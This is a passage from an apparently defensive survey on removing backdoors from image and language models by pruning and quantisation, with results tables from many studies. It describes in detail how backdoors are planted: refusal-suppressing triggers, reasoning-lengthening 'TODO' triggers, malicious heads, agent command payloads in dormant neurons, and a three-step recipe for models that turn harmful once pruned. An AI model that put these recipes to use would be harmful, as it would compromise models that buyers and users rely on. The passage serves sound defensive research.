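In their experiments, the largest loss in a single class came from pruning. When ANP removed a *BadNets* backdoor on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell by 1.9 points overall but by 52 points in one class. The worst-affected class was the attacker's target in all three repetitions. The neurons that push triggered images towards that class probably also help to recognise its genuine members, so deleting them weakens the backdoor but also reduces accuracy on the class. If the attacker had targeted a rare but important class, the buyer's model could lose much of its ability to recognise it.

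The other methods also reduced accuracy much more in some classes than overall. Against the same backdoor, fine-tuning and fine-pruning each lowered overall accuracy by about 0.6 points, but the worst class lost 14 points after fine-tuning and 16 after fine-pruning. I-BAU lowered overall accuracy by 4.6 points and accuracy in the worst class by 29. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair with a usable result, the target class was never the worst affected, so checking only a suspected target would miss most of these losses.

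Some of the smaller losses may be noise. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so after any change to a network, the worst of its 100 classes is likely to lose several points of accuracy by chance. Song and colleagues compared each network with itself before repair, but they did not measure the worst loss in a clean network given the same repairs.

The buyer can make the same comparison without knowing the trigger, but she needs enough labelled images. If she has 500 images spread evenly over 100 classes, each class has only five, and a single new error lowers that class's measured accuracy by 20 percentage points.

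## Pruning language models with backdoors

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A chat model writes its answer one token at a time, so a backdoor can change the content of the answer, make the model carry out a request it should refuse, or make the answer longer. A buyer who wants to prune a language model also has to decide which of its different parts to remove.

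### Attention heads and feed-forward neurons

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and feed-forward neurons.

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it takes a weighted average of information from the tokens it can see. In the sentence "a dull film", a head that helps to judge sentiment might put most of its weight on "dull". Pruning a head sets its output to zero. The standard version of BERT, a 2018 model for classifying text, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

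A feed-forward neuron works on one token at a time. In most recent models it computes two weighted sums of the token's vector, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a smooth function:

output = silu(gate) × up, where silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the gate is 5 and the up value is 2, the neuron's output is about 9.9. If the gate is −5 and the up value is unchanged, the output is about −0.07, so the neuron is nearly idle.

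### Choosing heads without the trigger

A trigger of one odd word tends to attract attention. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes heads in backdoored classifiers whose attention drifts to the trigger. Pruning the most influential type of drifting head improved accuracy on triggered film reviews by 22%. The experiment was a diagnosis, not a proposed defence. A buyer could not copy it directly because she would need the trigger to see the drift.

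Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six ways to choose which attention heads to prune without knowing the trigger. They used BERT to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and tested two attacks that rewrite a sentence without adding a suspicious word. HiddenKiller makes the sentence open with a subordinate clause, as in "When the lights came up, the audience had left." StyleBkd puts it in the style of the Bible or of poetry.

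The gradient rule measures how strongly the prediction error on clean sentences depends on each attention head's weights. The defender removes the heads with the smallest gradients first and stops when validation accuracy falls below 85%. The defender then goes back to the model as delivered, removes the same heads and fine-tunes it for three epochs. A variant also penalizes large weights during fine-tuning.

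The layer-wise rule removes the heads with the lowest variance, taking 20% of the heads in early layers and up to 80% in late ones. The Bayesian rule switches off random parts of the network many times and removes the heads with the lowest uncertainty. Another rule removes heads at random and combines several pruned models. The "reinforcement learning" rule usually removes the head with the lowest variance and sometimes a random one. As described, it uses the results only to decide when to stop.

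The flip rate in the table is the share of negative sentences that the model labels positive, which is what the attacker wants. PURE, an earlier defence, prunes low-variance heads and evens out the attention of the rest.

| Method | Syntax trigger: accuracy | Flip rate | Style trigger: accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 91.9% | 41.7% | 92.3% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 91.5% | 33.4% | 91.3% | 28.2% |
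| PURE | 91.6% | 34.5% | 91.7% | 29.5% |
| Gradient | 91.6% | 31.7% | 91.3% | 30.3% |
| Gradient with penalties | 92.7% | 33.6% | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| Layer-wise | 92.6% | 37.4% | 92.5% | 33.0% |
| Random, combined | 92.4% | 37.5% | 92.6% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 35.5% | 92.8% | 28.1% |
| Bayesian | 92.6% | 37.4% | 92.6% | 29.5% |

The gradient rule did best against the syntax trigger, cutting the flip rate by ten points. But raising the learning rate without pruning cut it by more than eight points, and results for that method varied by almost four points. Against the style trigger, the higher learning rate did as well as the best pruning rule, although the pruned model was 1.5 points more accurate. Chapagain and colleagues did not combine pruning with the higher learning rate.

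Layer-wise and Bayesian pruning, two of the more elaborate rules, did about as well as random pruning against the syntax trigger. Both left flip rates of 37.4%, compared with 37.5% for random pruning.

It is hard to tell how much of the backdoor remains at a flip rate of 30%, because the comparison doesn't include a model without a backdoor. Rewriting a sentence as scripture can blur its sentiment, so such a model would probably misclassify some of the rewritten sentences too. The defender in the comparison also has 60,570 clean training sentences, far more than someone who downloads a model is likely to have.

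Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, offer a reason why head pruning struggles when the trigger is the form of a whole sentence. Heads that respond to a trigger word concentrate on that word, while heads that respond to a sentence's form spread their attention over many tokens, which looks less unusual. In their tests on film-review sentiment with BERT, PURE cut the attack success rate to 17% for a word trigger but only to 35% for HiddenKiller's sentence-form trigger.

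Pruning also worked less well on a larger model. Averaged over ten combinations of attack and task, PURE left attack success at 26% on BERT and 38% on Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights. Fine-pruning left it at 30% and 45%, respectively.

Jin and colleagues keep the suspicious heads and retrain them to attend to the same tokens as the safe ones. This left average attack success at 16% on BERT and 24% on Llama-2-7B. However, their method finds suspicious heads by looking for those that behave almost identically when the trigger is present. In the deployment they describe, the system repairs the model only after an input produces this pattern, so the repair can't start until the attacker has used the backdoor.

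### Pruning models that write text

Removing large parts of a chat model can suppress a backdoor simply by making the model worse at everything. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested this on poisoned models by removing whole attention heads, whole feed-forward layers or individual weights. It measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 0.25.

One backdoor suppressed refusals about 21% of the time. Removing half of the attention heads reduced this to 10%, and removing half of the feed-forward layers reduced it to 7%. These pruned models kept about 75% of their original MMLU score, which *ToxScreen* cites as support for the idea that backdoors are more localised than general abilities. Zeroing half of all weights cut attack success to 2%, but MMLU fell to 0.30, not far above guessing.

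Another backdoor changed the sentiment of answers. Removing heads or layers cut its success rate from 46% to 26%, a relative drop of 43%, while the model's MMLU score fell from 0.58 to 0.44. Guessing would score 0.25, so the model lost 42% of its score above chance. Pruning therefore seems to have damaged the backdoor and the model about equally.

### DeCNIP: finding a substitute trigger

The methods that searched for backdoor neurons in image classifiers worked without the trigger by looking for other signs of a backdoor. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) introduce DeCNIP, which searches for a substitute trigger instead, in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. DeCNIP targets backdoors that make a chat model carry out harmful requests.

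The researchers planted backdoors in two models and found that the exact trigger was not always needed. In Llama-2-7B, the trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of harmful requests, "Magic" on 36% and "gic" on 32%. A defender might therefore succeed with a string that only partly activates the backdoor. But the comparison does not include requests without a trigger, so it can't rule out that planting the backdoor also weakened the model's refusals in general.

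DeCNIP has five steps:

1. Put three exclamation marks in front of 50 harmful requests, as a first guess at the trigger.
2. Replace these tokens one at a time to make the model's output resemble its output for 100 harmless requests. Gradients suggest which replacements to try.
3. Keep any string that makes the model carry out enough of the harmful requests.
4. Compare the average activation of each neuron with and without these strings, and flag the neurons that change most.
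5. Multiply the weights of the flagged neurons by 0.1.

The baseline in step 4 is the average of a neuron's activation on harmless requests and on harmful ones without a trigger. The method flags a neuron whose activation is positive both with and without the trigger if:

triggered − baseline > η and (triggered − baseline) / baseline > λ

It also flags a neuron whose activation changes sign by more than η, except in the gate. The next table shows the rule applied to four invented neurons, with the Llama-2-7B settings of η = 1 and λ = 0.25.

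| Neuron | Harmless | Harmful | Baseline | Harmful with trigger | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.0 | Yes |
| B | 9.5 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 11.5 | No, only 15% higher |
| C | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 | Yes, unless in the gate |
| D | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 | Yes |

Neuron D shows a weakness of the baseline. It is active on harmless requests with or without a backdoor, and the trigger raises its activation by making the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless. Li, Han and colleagues observed this shift in the models' later layers. Averaging over harmful and harmless requests hides that D's value of 2.9 is normal for a harmless request, so DeCNIP can flag neurons the model needs for ordinary work.

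### Weakening neurons instead of deleting them

DeCNIP flagged between 0.04% and 0.13% of neurons. Li, Han and colleagues call the method pruning, but deleting these neurons nearly destroyed the models' ability to write code. The table shows the results of using different multipliers in step 5 for an attack called VPI, whose trigger is "Discussing OpenAI". HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

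| Multiplier | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | HumanEval | Qwen3-8B: attack success | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deleted) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 48.5% | 41.7% | 79.5% |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% | 68.5% | 80.2% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 86.5% | 48.9% | 78.5% | 81.0% |

The flagged neurons do more than carry the backdoor. The model keeps almost all of its coding ability when they are weakened to a tenth of their strength, but loses almost all of it at a hundredth. The paper does not explain why that difference matters so much, but neurons like D would explain the damage from deletion. Weakened weights are still nonzero, so DeCNIP doesn't make the model smaller or reduce the compute needed to run it.

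On Llama-3.1-8B, any multiplier from 0.1 to 0.25 works well, but on Qwen3-8B the attack still works 42% of the time with a multiplier of 0.25. The coding score barely changes between these two settings, so a buyer could not use it to choose the right multiplier.

Li, Han and colleagues compared DeCNIP with seven other defences on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using four attacks on each. The other defences included the gradient rule of Chapagain and colleagues and Wanda, a common way to prune language models that scores each weight by its magnitude times the typical size of its input. The table averages the results over the five models.

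| Defence | Attack success | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 52.4% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| PURE | 31.8% | 10.8% |
| Gradient-based head pruning | 31.1% | 15.6% |
| Wanda | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| Fine-tuning on safety examples | 22.6% | 31.8% |
| DeCNIP, attacker's trigger | 2.5% | 50.8% |

The three pruning methods halved attack success but lowered the coding score by at least half. Head pruning, which had hardly affected BERT's accuracy on film reviews, did the most damage. DeCNIP reduced attack success by 96% and kept 97% of the coding score. Across all three tests of normal ability, the models kept about 97% of their scores, though Qwen2.5-7B lost 10% on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

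Some of DeCNIP's results are weaker than its averages. On Llama-2-7B, two of the four attacks still worked 16% of the time after DeCNIP. Fine-tuning did about as well as DeCNIP on Gemma-2-9B. It was slightly better at stopping attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, but it reduced that model's coding score from 75% to below 1%. In a separate test on Llama-2-70B, DeCNIP cut the average attack success rate from 56.5% to 7.3%.

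DeCNIP changes three weight matrices in each feed-forward layer. Leaving any one of them unchanged usually raised attack success by less than four percentage points. The exception was the output matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, where leaving it unchanged raised one attack's success rate from 0.4% to 11.1%.

### Could a buyer rely on DeCNIP?

In the experiments, step 3 kept a string if it worked at least 90% as often as the attacker's trigger. A buyer doesn't know that trigger, so she would have to guess the threshold. The search may return nothing if she sets it too high, and DeCNIP may weaken neurons that have little to do with the backdoor if she sets it too low.

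The search may also find strings in a clean model. DeCNIP borrows its search from GCG, a method for making ordinary chat models comply with harmful requests. The strings it found were mostly gibberish and had no obvious connection to the real triggers. Some of them may exploit general weaknesses in the models' refusals rather than the backdoor. DeCNIP also disabled the real triggers, which suggests that both kinds of string depend on some of the same neurons. The paper doesn't test DeCNIP on clean models, which would have shown how often it falsely detects a backdoor and how much it reduces the abilities of a model that doesn't have one.

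Li, Han and colleagues also did not test DeCNIP against an attacker who knows about it. An attacker may not need to adapt, because the method looks only for strings that make the model comply with harmful requests. The search has nothing to optimise if the backdoor instead makes the model insert a security flaw into ordinary code or praise a product.

### Antidote and models that never learned to refuse

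Antidote also prunes a chat model after fine-tuning, but it does not look for a trigger. It uses Wanda scores to find the weights that matter most on harmful examples, then deletes those weights in one step. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Antidote against BackdoorUnalign, an attack that uses a quotation in the style of Shakespeare to make the model comply with harmful requests.

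They used five small models with 1 to 4 billion weights. The ones marked "Instruct" were trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, while the others were base models without this training. The table shows how many of 50 harmful requests each model failed to refuse.

| Model | With trigger: before | After pruning | Without trigger: before | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
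| Llama-3B | 64% | 98% | 4% | 88% |
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 84% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-4B | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Antidote helped only Llama-3B-Instruct, where the attack still worked on 44% of requests. It made the base version of Llama-3B much worse, because the pruned model stopped refusing even without the trigger. The two Qwen results show no real change. On Qwen-4B-Instruct, the attack worked on only 4% of requests before pruning, and the rise to 6% is a difference of one request.

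The researchers counted an attack as successful if the output contained no refusal words such as "sorry". A model that wrote nonsense after pruning would also score highly, so the 88% for Llama-3B does not necessarily mean that the model began giving useful answers to harmful requests. Either outcome makes the model unusable, but only the useful answers would be dangerous.

Some of the changes with the trigger could be due to chance. In three separate experiments in the same survey, BackdoorUnalign succeeded on 96%, 64% and 74% of requests to Llama-3B before any defence. That 32-point spread is almost as large as the 34-point rise after Antidote. The jump from 4% to 88% without the trigger is much too large for chance to explain.

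Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that pruning of this kind depends on the model's safety training. This helps reconcile their results with those for DeCNIP, whose tests used models that already refused harmful requests. Pruning may remove a way around the refusals, but it cannot create refusals in a model that never learned them. The methods also differ in what they look for. DeCNIP compares the same requests with and without a trigger, while Antidote looks for weights involved in harmful text generally, which may include those the model uses to recognise and refuse harmful requests.

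Safe LoRA, a less destructive repair, caused fewer problems. It adjusts the weights that fine-tuning added so that they point in the same direction as the model's safety training. It lowered attack success by 8 to 26 points in four of the five models and raised compliance without the trigger by at most 4 points. But it requires both the base and instruction-trained versions of the model for comparison, and attack success remained at 62% or more on all three Llama models.

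Antidote also failed against EmbedX, a backdoor in text classifiers. EmbedX alters the embedding table, which gives each token its starting vector, so that several odd words lead to the same hidden trigger. In six tests on Llama models, attack success stayed close to 100%. On Qwen-4B, attack success fell by 37 and 55 points in two of three tests, but the classifier was already only about 50% accurate on those two tasks. In one of them, accuracy fell by another ten points.

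Li, Liu and colleagues attribute Antidote's failure to its pruning other layers and leaving the embedding table alone. This is only part of the explanation, because EmbedX also uses fine-tuning to teach the later layers to connect the hidden trigger with the attacker's label, and breaking that connection should stop the attack too. Antidote probably missed this connection because it used harmful text to choose which weights to prune, and harmful text has little to do with mislabelling a news article.

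### Payloads in replaced heads and dormant neurons

Attackers can also use pruning research to find parts of a model they can take over without anyone noticing. In *Pruning and Malicious Injection*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) remove the least useful attention head from each layer of a finished transformer and put a separately trained malicious one in its place. The attack worked on at least 99.5% of triggered inputs. It lowered accuracy on film reviews by 1.5 points for BERT, but by almost 11 for a smaller version of BERT. Other attacks use pruning itself as the trigger.

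Zhao, Sun and colleagues report that fine-pruning did not remove the backdoor. After they pruned feed-forward neurons in every layer, the attack still worked on 77% to 99.9% of triggered texts, while accuracy on clean texts had fallen to between 49% and 70%. Those figures come from the last pruning step, and a buyer would have stopped long before then. The results for standard BERT are identical on two different datasets, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

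They did not try pruning heads. They argue that fine-tuning on clean data cannot change the malicious head, because its weights have zero gradients when the trigger is absent. If so, the gradient rule of Chapagain and colleagues should remove that head early, since it prunes the heads with the smallest gradients first. If the gradients are not zero, fine-tuning can change the head. Either way, a buyer has a repair worth trying that the paper's experiments did not cover.

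Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, hide a payload in dormant feed-forward neurons, whose removal barely changes a model's normal predictions. Their targets are agents, language models that can run commands on a computer. In an 8-billion-weight model, they rewrote seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer. The model then issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and never in the harmless ones. The attack was less reliable on a 27-billion-weight model, working in 51% to 84% of runs. An AI agent, Claude Code, discovered the underlying weakness in February 2026.

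Fine-pruning looks well suited to this attack, because it deletes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. Zeng, Severi and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's neurons are candidates for this kind of pruning but leave open whether any rule would remove the payload. The choice of rule probably matters a lot. If the seven neurons were among the least active 1% in the last layer, deleting that 1% (about 120 neurons) would remove them all with little harm to the model's performance. Magnitude pruning might well leave them in place, since the attack makes large changes to a few sets of weights.

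Those large changes also make the attack detectable. A detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of tampered models without a clean copy for comparison, but it also flagged 9.7% of untampered ones. If one model in a hundred on a download site were tampered with, only about one in twelve flagged models would contain the backdoor. A buyer who can delete the suspicious neurons with little effort can tolerate that many false alarms more easily than one who has to discard the model.

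### Backdoors that make a model write too much

An attacker can also waste computing power by making a language model produce longer outputs. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a particular risk for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and often write too many even without an attack.

In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor whose strength the attacker can adjust. They fine-tuned five reasoning models on 100 ordinary examples and 200 in which the word "TODO" appeared once or twice after the question. In the poisoned examples, another model had padded the correct reasoning with one or two extra rounds of checking. The models learned to add more checking the more times the word appeared.

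With one "TODO", the models generated 2.2 to 4.4 times as many tokens as cleanly fine-tuned models did on the same questions, and with two, 2.9 to 5.8 times as many. Accuracy on triggered questions usually rose, perhaps because some of the extra checking was useful. On one set of mathematics problems, the smallest model scored 64% with two triggers, compared with 28% for its clean counterpart. A buyer who looked only at accuracy might prefer the attacked model, as with the sponge-poisoned face classifiers.

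*BadThink* (2025) describes another backdoor of this kind, which lengthens the reasoning without changing the final answer. A length limit would stop a model that never finishes its answer, but it works poorly against these backdoors. The longest average in *BadReasoner* was under 900 tokens, so a limit low enough to stop the attack could also cut off legitimate reasoning on a hard problem.

The total cost of an answer is roughly:

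total cost = number of tokens × average cost per token

Pruning can reduce the compute needed per token, if the hardware can take advantage of it, without changing the number of tokens. In one *BadReasoner* test, the clean model wrote 130 tokens per answer and the attacked model wrote 458. Suppose generating a token takes one unit of compute and pruning reduces this to 0.6 without changing answer length.

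| Model | Tokens | Cost before pruning | Cost after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 130 | 130 | 78 |
| Attacked | 458 | 458 | 275 |
| Attacked ÷ clean | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Pruning cuts the buyer's bill for triggered questions by 40%, but the attack still multiplies the cost by 3.5. A triggered answer from the pruned model costs more than twice as much as a clean answer did before pruning. Pruning would have to cut the cost per token by 72% to bring a triggered answer down to the original 130 units. It could also change the number of tokens, for example if a damaged model needed more steps to solve a problem, so the buyer should count tokens as well as measure energy or time.

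Yi and colleagues tested two defences, and neither worked. When they instructed the models to answer as concisely as possible, answers with two triggers were still 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as those without. After they fine-tuned the backdoored models on 100 new clean examples, the reasoning still grew longer with each added trigger. Fine-tuning had erased a memorised encryption key from Gemini Nano, but a general tendency to check too much may be harder to remove.

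They did not test pruning, although they cite *Fine-Pruning* for the fine-tuning defence. If the response to "TODO" depends on a few heads or neurons, removing them could bring the token count back to normal. The obvious test is to prune both a backdoored and a clean model, then count the tokens each writes with and without the trigger. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger cannot run this test, but she can look through her logs for simple questions that received unusually long answers.

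## Models built to turn malicious when compressed

In the experiments so far, the worst result of pruning was usually that the attack survived. But an attacker can also build a model that behaves well on delivery and becomes harmful once the buyer compresses it. Unlike the pruning-aware attack of 2018, which was designed to survive pruning, this attack depends on it, so a buyer who prunes the model as a precaution triggers the harmful behavior.

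### A correction that pruning deletes

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, built this attack into chat models. The attacker starts with a finished model and takes three steps:

1. Run sample text through the model and score each weight by how likely pruning is to keep it.
2. Train the model to behave harmfully, changing only the 50% of weights with the highest scores.
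3. Train it to behave well again, changing only the 1% or 5% of weights with the lowest scores.

The last step leaves the harmful changes in place and adds a correction that cancels them. In both training steps, the attacker also penalises the model for answering ordinary questions differently from the original model, which preserves its general ability.

In the invented example below, the model refuses a harmful request when one neuron's total is below zero. The neuron has ten large weights and ten tiny ones, and each of its inputs equals 1. Pruning deletes the tiny weights.

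| Stage | Sum of large weights | Sum of tiny weights | Total | Total after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 (refuses) | −0.1 (refuses) |
| After harmful training | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 (answers) | 0.1 (answers) |
| After the correction | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 (refuses) | 0.1 (answers) |

Each tiny weight has to move by only 0.02 to hide the attack.

### Predicting the buyer's choice

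The attack works only if the buyer deletes the weights that hold the correction, and the attacker doesn't know how she will prune. Egashira and colleagues targeted the three methods available in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Each method gives a weight w a score and deletes the weights that score lowest:

magnitude: |w|

Wanda: |w| × ‖x‖

SparseGPT: w² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

Here x lists the values of the weight's input across the calibration data, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. X holds all the inputs to the layer, j is the index of the weight's input, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the inverse stable. Magnitude pruning ranks weights across a whole layer, Wanda ranks them separately for each output neuron, and SparseGPT ranks them within blocks. SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to keep the layer's outputs close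 to their original values.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and λ is zero, the SparseGPT score becomes w² × ‖x‖². This is the square of the Wanda score, so both scores rank the weights in the same order. The next table applies the scores to the six weights used to introduce magnitude pruning, with a large input for the fourth. Each method deletes three of them.

| Weight | ‖x‖ | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT, simplified | Deleted by |
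|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | None |
| −0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | All three |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | Wanda, SparseGPT |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | Magnitude |
| −0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | None |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | All three |

The three methods differ in whether they delete the weights 0.3 and 0.02, but all of them delete −0.05 and 0.04, which also have the lowest Wanda scores. An attacker who hides the correction in those two weights does not need to know which method the buyer will use.

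The prediction was also accurate on real models. The attacker calculated Wanda scores on the original model with general web text, while the simulated buyer pruned the altered model with Wikipedia text. Across five models and seven ways of pruning, the buyer deleted at least 91% of the weights that held the correction, and usually more than 99%. If those weights had been chosen at random, pruning 20% of the model would have deleted only about 20% of them.

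### Results with unattacked controls

Egashira and colleagues gave each model 300 harmful requests and had another language model judge the answers. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer, with the figure for the original, unattacked model in brackets. 2:4 pruning sets two of every four consecutive weights to zero, a pattern that some chips can use to run faster.

| Pruning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
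|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% (7.7%) | 2.0% (7.3%) | 3.0% (3.0%) |
| Magnitude, 20% | 95.7% (8.0%) | 92.3% (9.0%) | 94.3% (2.7%) |
| Wanda, 20% | 93.0% (9.3%) | 93.3% (6.7%) | 91.7% (2.3%) |
| Wanda, 50% | 93.0% (22.0%) | 92.3% (16.3%) | 80.7% (3.7%) |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 76.7% (29.0%) | 63.7% (29.3%) | 75.3% (21.7%) |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 78.7% (9.0%) | 22.0% (6.0%) | 92.7% (3.3%) |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 86.7% (17.3%) | 36.0% (14.3%) | 89.3% (5.0%) |
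| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 50.7% (25.0%) | 19.3% (18.7%) | 70.7% (17.0%) |

Before pruning, the attacked Llama answered fewer harmful requests than the original, so it would have scored better on a safety test. After 50% Wanda pruning, the attacked Qwen answered 93.0% of harmful requests and the original Qwen answered 22.0%. The attack therefore accounts for 71 percentage points of the attacked Qwen's rate, while pruning alone raised the original's rate by 14 points.

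The attack was much weaker in some settings. With 2:4 SparseGPT, the attacked Llama was barely worse than the original, so pruning alone explains nearly all of its harmful answers. Another version of the attack made models include the word "McDonald's" in their answers. It succeeded on 99.5% of questions to Qwen after 50% Wanda pruning, but on only 4.7% of questions to Llama after 2:4 SparseGPT. In a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, the word appeared in 0.6% of answers under the same SparseGPT setting. A third version, which made models refuse harmless questions, had success rates from 21.4% to 98.7% across the three models in the table.

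SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights to reproduce the outputs of the unpruned model, which behaves well, and this probably explains much of its resistance to the attack. It is less likely that the attacker predicted poorly which weights would be pruned, because 50% SparseGPT pruning still deleted 99.8% of the correction's weights in Llama.

A careful buyer might notice a problem with the modified Qwen before pruning it. The version that answers harmful requests scored 68.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80.1% for the original. The buyer would need the original's score for comparison, which is easy to get when the original is public.

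### What ordinary pruning does to refusals

Pruning can also make a model give more harmful answers when no attacker has tampered with it, as the bracketed figures show. Pruning by 20% changed the share of harmful answers by less than two percentage points in these three models, but 2:4 pruning with Wanda raised it from 3.0% to 21.7% in OLMo. The share rose less in Gemma-2-9B, from 0% to 6.0% under the same pruning.

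Heavy pruning also made the models less capable. Qwen's average score on five tests of general ability fell from 71.2% to 57.0% after 50% Wanda pruning and to 37.6% after 2:4 pruning. A model can give few harmful answers because it is broken. After 50% magnitude pruning, Qwen answered only 5.7% of harmful requests, but it scored zero on both programming and mathematics.

Refusals seem to depend on a small part of a model. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which deleting 1% to 5% of neurons, chosen for their role in safety, badly weakened refusals but had little effect on general ability. Its remedy is to prune such neurons gradually and fine-tune the model after each round, so that refusals come to depend on more of the network.

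A pruning method can also protect these neurons. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method designed to do this, with refusal rates up to 50% higher than those of a standard method with the same computing budget. Pruning aimed at unsafe behaviour can also strengthen refusals. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), the refusal rate rose from 55.7% to 93.2% on one test set. The choice of which weights to delete therefore matters at least as much as the number deleted.

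### Three countermeasures and their costs

Egashira and colleagues tested three defences against the version that answers harmful requests. The first replaces the usual calibration text with harmful requests and refusals. The other two restore 5% of the weights after pruning. "Ideal" restoration chooses these weights using the scores from before the attack, while "practical" restoration uses only the model the buyer has. The table shows the share of harmful requests answered after 50% pruning.

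| Model and method | No defence | Safety calibration | Ideal restoration | Practical restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Wanda | 93.0% | 90.3% | 14.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama, Wanda | 92.3% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 35.7% |
| OLMo, Wanda | 80.7% | 86.7% | 5.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, SparseGPT | 86.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 34.0% |
| Llama, SparseGPT | 36.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| OLMo, SparseGPT | 89.3% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 54.7% |

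Safety calibration nearly eliminated the attack under SparseGPT but did not help under Wanda. Wanda uses calibration data only to measure the size of each input. SparseGPT also uses it to adjust the remaining weights, so the pruned model learns to reproduce the unpruned model's refusals. Under SparseGPT, safety calibration lowered the average benchmark score by 3.6 points, on top of the loss from pruning.

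Practical restoration often fails because the attacker's second round of training enlarges the weights that hold the correction, so they no longer have the lowest scores. Their scores are still low enough for pruning to delete them. A buyer with the original public model could calculate the earlier scores and come close to the ideal result. She might do this if the altered model has a feature she wants, but otherwise she could use the original.

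The third defence fine-tunes the pruned model while keeping the deleted weights at zero. In a test on Qwen after 2:4 pruning, fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data improved the model's general ability but did not stop the attack. When half of the data consisted of refusals of harmful requests, the attack's success rate fell to near zero after five training steps, and general ability improved just as much. Five steps use 160 examples at the batch size of 32 used for the attack.

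However, the buyer has to know which behaviour to correct. Refusal data would be a poor remedy for a model that advertises restaurants or refuses harmless questions. The test also favoured the defender, because the refusals came from the same dataset that the attacker used to build the correction.

Quantising the pruned Qwen model did not remove the attack. Across all three harmful behaviours, the attack's success rate after quantisation was between 85% and 128% of its previous rate.

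### Quantisation as a clean-up method

Rounding the weights usually leaves an ordinary backdoor working. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, planted *BadNets* backdoors in two ResNet-18 networks and then quantised the networks.

| Images | Measure | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.8% | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
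| GTSRB | Accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| GTSRB | Attack success | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

On CIFAR-10, 4-bit rounding damaged the network's normal behaviour far more than it damaged the backdoor. The 8-bit test is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the network may have stayed at full precision. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's dynamic quantisation, which normally converts fully connected layers but not convolutions, and ResNet-18 has only one fully connected layer.

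Quantisation can also hide a backdoor from a detector. Neural Cleanse found both backdoors at full precision but neither after 8-bit quantisation. On CIFAR-10, the target class needed a smaller trigger than the others at full precision (a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1), but after quantisation the search returned 27.9 for every class. The identical values suggest that the search got no useful gradient from the quantised network and only shrank the pattern. Pandey and Ye advise running detectors before quantisation, although the other four detectors they tried failed even at full precision.

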